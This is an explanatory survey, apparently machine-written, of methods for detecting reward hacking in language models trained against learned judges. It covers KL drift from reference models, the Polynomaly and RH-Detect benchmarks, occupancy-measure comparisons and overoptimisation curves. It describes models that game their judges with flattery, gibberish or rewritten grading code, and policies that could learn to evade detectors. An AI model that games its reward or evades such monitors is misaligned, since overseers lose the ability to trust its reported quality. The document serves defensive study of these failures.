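# Detecting reward hacking in language models trained against learned judges

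## Learned judges, reference models and how drift is measured

Developers usually build a language model in stages. First they train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large body of text, which produces the pretrained model. Then they fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this stage as the foundation for later training. The next stage is often reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A program can often score sums or computer code. There is usually no such program for a summary or a short story, so developers commonly use another trained model, called a learned judge.

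Learned judges make mistakes, and a model trained against one for long enough may come to produce responses that the judge scores too highly. Its scores then rise without the intended gain in quality. This is reward hacking, and an exploit is a particular kind of response that the judge overrates. The scores alone don't reveal reward hacking, because they also rise when the model improves as intended. One way to look for it is to compare the trained model with a reference model, usually the one it started from, and examine the drift between them, meaning any change in outputs, harmful or not.

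### Training against a learned judge

Learned judges come in several forms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates discriminative reward models, which turn a prompt and a response directly into a score, from generative ones, which write a critique and derive the score from it. Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the one a person preferred. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred response, r₂ the score of the rejected one and σ the logistic function. Because this loss depends only on r₁ − r₂, only differences between scores are meaningful.

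Judges of this kind are useful but often wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that reward models predicted the choices of people who had not supplied their training data 69.6% of the time. The people who had supplied it agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so much of the shortfall reflects human disagreement, but a policy can find and exploit the judge's errors whatever their cause.

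The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round, it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used this loop with an especially simple judge, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to estimate whether a text is positive. The policy, a version of GPT-2, continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. Its reward was the classifier's log odds that the resulting text was positive.

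With nothing keeping it close to ordinary English, the policy ended up giving the same reply to every excerpt printed in the paper: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. Every part of the loop had worked correctly, but the classifier had learned from real reviews, and presumably none of them looked like this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general explanation that high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

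The judge's score is called the proxy reward. To find out how quality changed, researchers need a stronger measure that they keep out of training. This gold reward may come from human raters or a larger reward model. Gibberish is easy to recognise without one, but other cases are harder. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise, using a judge that had learned from human choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The copies were also mostly accurate, in 26 of the 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of the 30 news summaries that the researchers checked. One reading is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, since the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues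 also suspected that labellers who worked fast were just checking for copied text. The human raters may have shared the judge's error, and it is unclear whether the result was a hack or a modest success.

### Which model to compare with

Four kinds of reference model are in use. The pretrained model has been trained only on raw text. The starting model is the checkpoint at which optimisation against the judge began, usually after fine-tuning on demonstrations. An auditor who has neither may use an earlier release or another policy they trust.

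Most studies measure drift from the model that reinforcement learning starts with, rather than from the pretrained model. The InstructGPT team used its fine-tuned starting model, as did *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured from a policy already trained for two passes over human demonstrations. This choice makes sense because drift then starts at zero, and all of it comes from training against the judge.

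Drift measured from the pretrained model includes everything the model learned from demonstrations, such as tone, layout and the habit of answering questions at all. This makes the judge's influence harder to isolate. However, if fine-tuning on demonstrations already favoured the judge's errors, that shift is included too, whereas a comparison with the starting model for reinforcement learning would miss it. This is plausible because InstructGPT chose its final fine-tuned model by the reward model's score on held-out prompts. Choosing among a few checkpoints is weak pressure compared with reinforcement learning, but it still means that the judge influenced the choice of starting model.

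There is little evidence on what difference a pretrained reference makes in practice. In one set of InstructGPT experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers penalised drift from pretrained GPT-3 to try to restore abilities that training had damaged. The penalty did not restore them even at 100 times its default strength, and the researchers reported similar results with either of the two reference models. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) also measures drift from the pretrained model, and weights each step by how certain that model was of its prediction. The weighted penalty worked better than the ordinary one, but the experiments measured only accuracy on addition problems. In the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues, the pretrained GPT-2 was itself the starting model, so the two possible references were the same. None of the three studies examined whether a pretrained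 reference makes exploits easier to see.

### KL divergence, worked by hand

The commonest measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y, and ρ(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. The log-ratio of a response is log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], which is positive if the policy favours the response more than the reference did. KL is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses:

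KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue and only three responses are possible: a short correct answer, a fuller and better one, and a reply that flatters the questioner and explains nothing. The judge scores the flattering reply too highly, and training has made the policy more likely to produce it.

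| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.28 |
| Fuller answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.95 | 1.36 |

The contributions add up to 1.08 nats. If training against a better judge instead produced a policy that gives the fuller answer 70% of the time and flatters 10% of the time, the two lower rows would trade places and the sum would still be 1.08 nats. The KL is therefore the same for the policy that got worse and the one that improved.

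The divergence also depends on which model's responses are used for the average. Averaging log[ρ(y|x)/π(y|x)] over the reference model's responses gives KL(ρ‖π), which is 0.91 nats for the table. *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) explains that large contributions arise where the distribution that supplies the average puts much probability and the other puts little. The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If the reference model had flattered only once in a thousand replies, with the missing probability going to the fuller answer, KL(π‖ρ) would rise from 1.08 to 4.24 nats, while KL(ρ‖π) would rise only from 0.91 to 1.24. KL(π‖ρ), called the reverse KL in reinforcement learning, therefore responds strongly when a policy often does what the reference almost never did, while KL(ρ‖π), the forward KL, responds more to things the policy has stopped doing.

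A language model writes a response token by token. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its token log-ratios, and KL for whole responses is the expected value of that sum. Log-ratios also add across checkpoints, so the policy's log-ratio against the pretrained model equals its log-ratio against the starting model plus the starting model's log-ratio against the pretrained model. A measurement against the pretrained model therefore combines the changes from both stages of training.

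Many researchers divide the total by the number of tokens and report a per-token average. This choice can change how large the drift looks. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their policies at 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token; over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same total would be 0.01 nats per token. A policy that has only learned to write answers twice as long can double its total with no change in the average. An exploit confined to a single opening phrase adds several nats to the total but almost nothing to the average of a long answer.

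### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the sum in the definition for a real model, because the number of possible responses is unlimited. A simple way to estimate it is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-ratio of each one's probabilities under the two models, and take the mean. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, and that its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by the number of samples. The estimate can also be negative, even though KL is never negative.

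In the three-response example, a single draw from the policy in the table gives an estimate of 1.95 with probability 0.7, zero with probability 0.1 and −1.39 with probability 0.2, but never the true value of 1.08. The standard deviation of a single-draw estimate is 1.36, which is larger than the true value. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the standard error to about 0.14.

Length makes the problem worse for whole-response KL, because each log-ratio is then a sum of hundreds or thousands of noisy terms. If token log-ratios were independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, their sum would have a standard deviation of 2 nats for a 100-token response and more than 6 for a 1,000-token response. But they aren't independent, because an early choice of language or format shifts the odds of much that follows, and positive correlation between terms widens the scatter. A gap of a nat or two between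 two checkpoints, measured on a few dozen long answers, may well be just sampling error.

Reinforcement-learning code therefore often uses estimators with less scatter. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three, each for samples from the policy, with r standing for reference probability divided by policy probability:

- k1 = −log r, the plain log-ratio
- k2 = ½(log r)², never negative but biased
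- k3 = (r − 1) − log r, never negative and unbiased

k3 adds r − 1 to the log-ratio. This term averages zero and tends to be high when the log-ratio is low, so it reduces the spread without changing the average. In the flattery example, k3 averages exactly 1.08 and the standard deviation falls from 1.36 to 0.42, while k2 averages 1.52, about 40% too high. Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k3 had little advantage over k1 (1.7 times the true value compared with 2), and k2 was 25% too high on average.

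The k3 estimator performed better on Schulman's normal distributions than it did on text from a language model. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write favourable film reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain estimator averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, computed on whole responses, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varies more because it depends on the ratio r, which becomes enormous when the policy occasionally writes a hostile review of the kind that the reference model wrote often. A single such sample can then dominate the average.

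Amini and colleagues use Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique, to derive another estimator. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, whereas the plain method uses only the token that the policy drew. The estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the plain average; in the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11. It requires every next-token probability from both models, but many logs contain only the probability of the token drawn.

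Current libraries also apply k3 one token at a time. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only for tokens that the policy itself sampled. On text from any other source, the formula still returns a non-negative number, but it doesn't estimate KL in either direction. This matters when auditing a policy by scoring a fixed set of stored answers.

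### KL as a penalty and KL as a gauge

KL has two jobs in this field. As a penalty it is part of what the policy optimises. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the judge's score, so that the policy received

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is now the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim was to keep the text varied and coherent, and to keep the policy within the range where the judge's scores meant something. The strength matters. In the InstructGPT experiments human ratings were poor both with no penalty and with β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

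KL can be used purely as a measurement, taken during or after training without affecting the policy. Gao and colleagues used it this way in most of their runs, setting the explicit penalty to zero and recording how far the policy had moved as its gold reward first rose and later fell. When they did vary the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

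Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty coefficient, β, ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β at every step, by up to 2%, to steer KL towards a target of 6 or 10 nats. A KL of 10 nats in such a run reflects the target the researchers chose, so it is not evidence for or against an exploit.

Some recent recipes omit the penalty altogether, and *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) names DAPO as one of them. Drift may still be restrained if the algorithm limits each update, as the widely used PPO does. PPO limits the distance from a recent version of the policy, and Gao and colleagues observed that this also slows drift from the starting model. Drift can still be measured after a run without a penalty if the reference checkpoint has been kept. But a threshold taken from penalised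 runs may not carry over, because a policy trained without the penalty can drift further for harmless reasons.

### What a detector has to do

Useful training also causes drift, often a great deal. Ziegler and colleagues trained a sentiment policy to a KL of 10 nats from the original model, using a judge trained on human choices, and it won 88% of comparisons with that model. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model it was trained from 85% of the time. A test that only detects change would flag both, so a detector of reward hacking has to separate harmful drift from the drift that any successful training produces. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

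Two statistics describe how well a detector separates bad cases from good ones. The detector gives each case a score, and an auditor raises an alarm when the score is above some threshold. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that set off the alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

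Suppose KL itself is the detector, and three hacked policies have KL values of 12, 9 and 4 nats while four sound ones have values of 10, 5, 3 and 2. There are twelve ways to pair a hacked policy with a sound one, and the hacked policy has the higher KL in nine of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. An alarm at 8 nats catches two of the three hacked policies and wrongly flags one of the four sound ones, a false positive rate of 25%.

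A detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm when hacking is rare. If ten checkpoints in a thousand are hacked and the false positive rate is 5%, the auditor gets about 50 false alarms, and five flags in six are wrong even if the detector catches every hacked checkpoint. AUROC also depends on whether the detector is ranking whole policies or single responses, which are different tasks. Most of all, it depends on the unhacked cases used in the test. If they are all untrained copies of the reference model, almost any measure of drift will score close to 1, and the test will show only that training changes a model. The unhacked cases need to include policies that drifted just as far from the reference model and improved.

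## Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one: the Polynomaly benchmark

Before researchers measured drift to look for reward hacking in language models, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested a similar idea on simulated control problems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained small neural networks to drive cars in a traffic simulator and to set restrictions in a COVID simulator. They wrote deliberately flawed proxy rewards by hand instead of using a learned judge. They also wrote a true reward, which they kept out of training.

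More capable policies often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so a developer who had watched only weaker policies would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues therefore framed detection as an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy and one of unknown quality, and must classify the unknown one as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

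### The trusted policy and the flawed rewards

A trusted policy is one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best available. Pan and colleagues used small or medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. The trusted policy serves as the reference model, but the unknown policy was not trained from it. Two acceptable policies trained separately can differ a lot, so the distance between them has no natural zero point, unlike the distance between a policy and the model it started from.

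The rewards had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity in place of the goal, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reused the traffic and COVID simulators and describes one such hack. In the traffic simulator, cars on an on-ramp have to merge into highway traffic. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The hacking policy keeps its car stopped on the ramp, so highway traffic flows quickly and the average speed is high, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive. In the COVID simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.

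### From action distributions to an anomaly score

The detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator and samples its state at regular intervals. For each sampled state, it compares the probabilities that the unknown and trusted policies give to the possible actions, and measures the distance between the two distributions. It then combines the distances from the whole run into one score.

Pan and colleagues used two distances. Let P be the unknown policy's distribution over actions a, Q the trusted policy's, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

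JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Hellinger distance, as they defined it, is

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions such as acceleration. (Most textbooks call this the squared Hellinger distance.) Both are symmetric and bounded, JSD by 0.69 nats and H by 1. This is convenient here, because KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite if the unknown policy ever does something to which the trusted policy gives zero probability.

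Suppose the unknown policy stops on the ramp with probability 0.9 and merges with probability 0.1, while the trusted policy has these probabilities reversed. The average M gives each action probability 0.5, JSD is 0.37 nats, and H is 0.4.

The last step is to take either the mean of these distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The two measures can rank policies differently. If a policy agrees exactly with the trusted one at nine sampled states and has H = 0.4 at the tenth, its mean is 0.04 and its range is 0.4. Another policy with H = 0.1 at all ten states has a mean of 0.1 and a range of zero. The second policy is therefore more suspicious by the mean but less suspicious by the range.

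### Results on five subtasks

Pan and colleagues built the test set by training networks of different sizes. One author labelled each policy by its true reward relative to the others, and the benchmark left out ambiguous cases. This makes the task easier than real auditing, where borderline policies must also be judged. The scores below are AUROC, given as percentages.

| Subtask | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
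|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong quantity | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong quantity | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one subtask. Mean Jensen–Shannon does best on the bottleneck and worst on COVID, where range Hellinger reaches 88.1%. The COVID result would fit a policy that departs sharply from the trusted one at a few decisions and agrees with it elsewhere, though this cannot be confirmed from the scores alone. An auditor without the labels would not know which detector to rely on.

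The figures also rest on only 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. The bottleneck subtask has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so a detector that scored 88.9% ordered 24 of them correctly. On COVID, 45.2% is 19 pairs out of 42 and 88.1% is 37. A detector that ordered the 13 COVID policies at random would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The 45.2% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The 88.1% is a little more than two standard deviations above chance, but it is the best of three detectors' scores on that subtask, which makes a lucky result more likely. The table is good evidence that none of these detectors is reliable on every subtask, but it covers too few policies to rank them with confidence.

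Pan and colleagues also warned that if a low anomaly score earns reward during training, the policy will be optimised against the detector too, and may find a hack that the detector scores as normal. Their AUROC figures describe policies that had no incentive to evade detection, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would work on policies trained to evade it.

### Why distance between actions can mislead

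Laidlaw and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for such failures. As with KL, the size of a change in probabilities need not match the size of its consequences. In their example, a slightly higher probability of a sharp turn is enough to send a car on a cliff road over the edge.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the point exact with a two-state problem. The agent earns nothing in the first state, where one particular action moves it permanently to the second state, which earns 1 per step. Suppose the safe policy takes that action 5% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. The safe policy then earns about 84% of the highest possible return. A policy that never takes the action earns nothing, but its KL divergence from the safe policy in the first state is only 0.05 nats. The best policy takes the action immediately, and its KL divergence there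 is 3.0 nats. A detector based on action distance would therefore flag the best policy and pass the one that earns nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that both errors can be made arbitrarily extreme in a suitably chosen problem.

The trusted policy may also be a poor baseline in the states that matter most. The detector compares the two policies in the states the unknown policy visits, including some the trusted policy would never have reached. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a policy learned from human data may act strangely in unfamiliar states, in which case the distance between the policies there, large or small, is weak evidence about reward hacking.

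Their alternative was to compare where the policies go. A policy's occupancy measure μ is the distribution of states, or of states and actions together, that it visits, with later steps discounted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and J is the normalised return, then for any reward function

|J(safe) − J(π)| ≤ Σ |μ_safe(s, a) − μ_π(s, a)|

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. A policy that visits nearly the same states and actions as the safe one therefore cannot be much worse, even if nobody knows the true reward. The bound says nothing of the kind about a policy that goes elsewhere, which could be much worse or much better.

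Realistic simulators have too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action, and used its scores to estimate the KL between occupancy measures. They then split every training run into ten segments and tested which distance better predicted hacking, which they defined as a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the safe policy.

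| Environment | AUROC, visited states and actions | AUROC, action distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato-watering grid | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin dosing | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy did better than action distance in all four environments. But action distance did far better here than in Polynomaly, reaching 0.98 in traffic, and the choice of test cases may explain part of the difference. Many of the training runs here used a penalty to keep the policy close to the safe one. Segments from those runs are easy to recognise as unhacked because the policy has barely changed. Polynomaly's acceptable policies had no such penalty.

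Using distance to separate a hack from a real improvement is harder. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a version of this in four small grid worlds, comparing a safe policy, a hacking policy trained on the flawed reward and an improved policy trained on the true one. The researchers scored each policy by its proxy return minus λ times its occupancy distance from the safe policy, and looked for any positive λ that would rank the improved policy first. When the hack earns more proxy reward than the improvement, this can only work if the hack is also farther from the safe policy. λ must then be large enough to rank the hack below the improvement but small enough to keep the improvement above the safe policy. In many cases no such value existed. A detector needs only the hack to be farther away, which is an easier condition to meet, so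 the result doesn't measure how often a plain distance threshold would fail, but it does show that comparing visited states is not a general solution.

For language models, the distinction between actions and states mostly disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, under assumptions that rarely hold outside it. Intuitively, each action adds a token and the state is the text so far, so a record of the states is also a record of the actions. Replacing KL with an occupancy measure would therefore gain little in that setting.

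### RH-Detect and the move to reading transcripts

Recent work on detection is much larger in scale, and much of it no longer compares policies. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows, with a common format and six categories of behaviour, which range from padding an answer with words that raise its score to rewriting the code that checks it. Many of the cases involve tests and grading programs, not learned judges. The task is to determine whether a single response or a single record of an agent's work contains a hack, rather than whether a policy hacks, as in Polynomaly.

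The main experiment used 5,021 such transcripts from six of the datasets. Quan and colleagues asked six language models, none trained for the task, to estimate the probability of reward hacking in each one. AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At a threshold of 50%, Qwen wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean transcripts and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. On style gaming, the category most similar to exploiting a learned judge's preferences, the four strongest models with results on all six datasets were right 91% to 95% of the time.

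These four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long tool-using sessions, than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, however, was more accurate on the long sessions. Quan and colleagues caution that the two groups of datasets also differ in length, in the kinds of hack and in how people checked the labels, so tool use may not be the cause.

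Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect reward hacking, training it on five datasets at a time and testing it on the sixth. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with gains on five of the six held-out datasets. The exception was School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable metric, where AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on free-form responses gave an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples of the same format but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, lower than before training. A detector can evidently learn features specific to its training data rather than general signs of reward hacking.

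The detectors in RH-Detect read only the transcript and use no reference model. The "base" model in the results is the detector before fine-tuning. The data would not support much of a comparison with a reference model either. Many transcripts come from closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, whose earlier checkpoints outsiders cannot obtain. In four of the six datasets, the hacks came from a model that was prompted to hack. The same weights can then produce both the hack and the clean answer, so comparing policies would reveal no difference. We therefore cannot tell from RH-Detect's high scores whether a reference model would improve a detector that already reads transcripts well.

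*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to a form of comparison, but without using probabilities. Its detector is a language-model agent that reads a training run's prompts, responses, visible scores and grading rubrics. The agent contrasts early checkpoints with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how often it occurs and narrows down the step at which it began. It raises an alarm only if a proposed shortcut survives these checks. The early checkpoints take the place of the trusted policy, so nobody has to train and approve a separate one. The drawback is that if an exploit is already common in the earliest checkpoints, the later ones would show little contrast with them.

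## Divergence and true quality when a reward model is optimised

Knowing how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference model makes that distance easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family, and many later studies follow their design. As they optimised a policy against a proxy reward model, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. They called this overoptimisation.

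### A reward model in place of human raters

Tracing such a curve takes a very large number of quality judgements, and human ones are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the rater, or gold model. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train proxies and kept 10,000 to test them. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

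The researchers then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they sampled n responses from the policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest, which left the policy's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they updated the weights with PPO. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

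One example is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the larger search turned up a response that the proxy badly overrated, a rambling sentence about a tornado with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But with n = 30,000 the proxy chose a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single questions often depart from the average curve in this way, so the curve is a poor guide to whether any one response is an exploit.

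The pothole's score also suggests that the gold model is an imperfect measure of quality. It can stand in for human raters, but the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold model and a proxy overrate the same kind of response, the curve will show the exploit as an improvement.

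### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n leaves no new set of weights from which to read a response's probability, so Gao and colleagues calculated its KL with a formula that was already in use:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking responses by proxy score. For each response, let u be the probability that the reference model writes something that scores no higher. If no single response has much probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for one draw, and the highest u among n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of the winning response is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner, the average log-ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

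The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. It also doesn't depend on the judge, so a judge that ranks responses perfectly and one whose scores are unrelated to quality produce the same KL at the same n. For best-of-n, KL therefore measures the amount of search and cannot by itself reveal an exploit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the reference model gives two answers with equal probability and the judge scores one of them higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

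The formula's error is small when n times the reference model's probability of the winning response is far below 1, as is often the case for long free-form answers. When the product is large, the error can grow without limit. For prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20. Published best-of-n curves may therefore place some policies farther from the reference model than they are. The gold scores on those curves are unaffected, but the peak may occur at a lower KL than plotted.

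### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of KL. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change: shifting a normal distribution twice as far makes the KL four times as large. Taking the square root gives something closer to an ordinary distance. They fitted one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

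R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and on the proxy (this β is not the strength of a KL penalty). In both formulas, αd is a gain that grows linearly with distance, and the β term is a loss that eventually exceeds it.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that gains grow at most in proportion to the square root of KL when the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. The proof does not cover heavy-tailed rewards.

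Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats. The reinforcement learning curve, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, peaks at about d = 4.5, or 20 nats.

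| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 148 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.42 | 0.90 |

At 10 nats of divergence, the best-of-n policy has lost a third of its peak gain in true quality, while the reinforcement-learning policy is still improving. An alarm set at 8 nats would come too late for the best-of-n policy and be a false alarm for the reinforcement-learning policy.

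The best-of-n law passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve matched the new scores well. They did not test the reinforcement learning law on data collected after choosing its form, but they fit it to low KL values and checked how well it extrapolated to higher ones. This law's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

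They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself. This is inconvenient for developers, who normally see the proxy reward and the KL divergence but have no gold model.

### Why gold reward falls

Ordinary noise in the judge's scores explains some of the shortfall but not the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for lucky noise, and the share of each gain that is real is

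gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true quality. The proxy overstates the improvement, but more optimisation still helps.

The first kind of error alone does not make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. They associated α with the first kind of error and β with the second. On this reading, proxy reward may already be well above gold reward while gold reward is still rising, so a detector that looks only for the point where gold reward starts to fall would miss that gap.

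### When KL locates the peak

For a fixed method and judge, KL is a good guide to where gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A developer who had measured the curve for the small policy could therefore have made a reasonable guess about the larger one, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

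The position of the peak depends on the judge. The fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and in the reinforcement-learning fits only β changed, while α was the same for every size. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small change in β moves it a long way. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.16 moves the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 nats to 70. An error of the same size in estimating β would misplace the alarm by the same amount.

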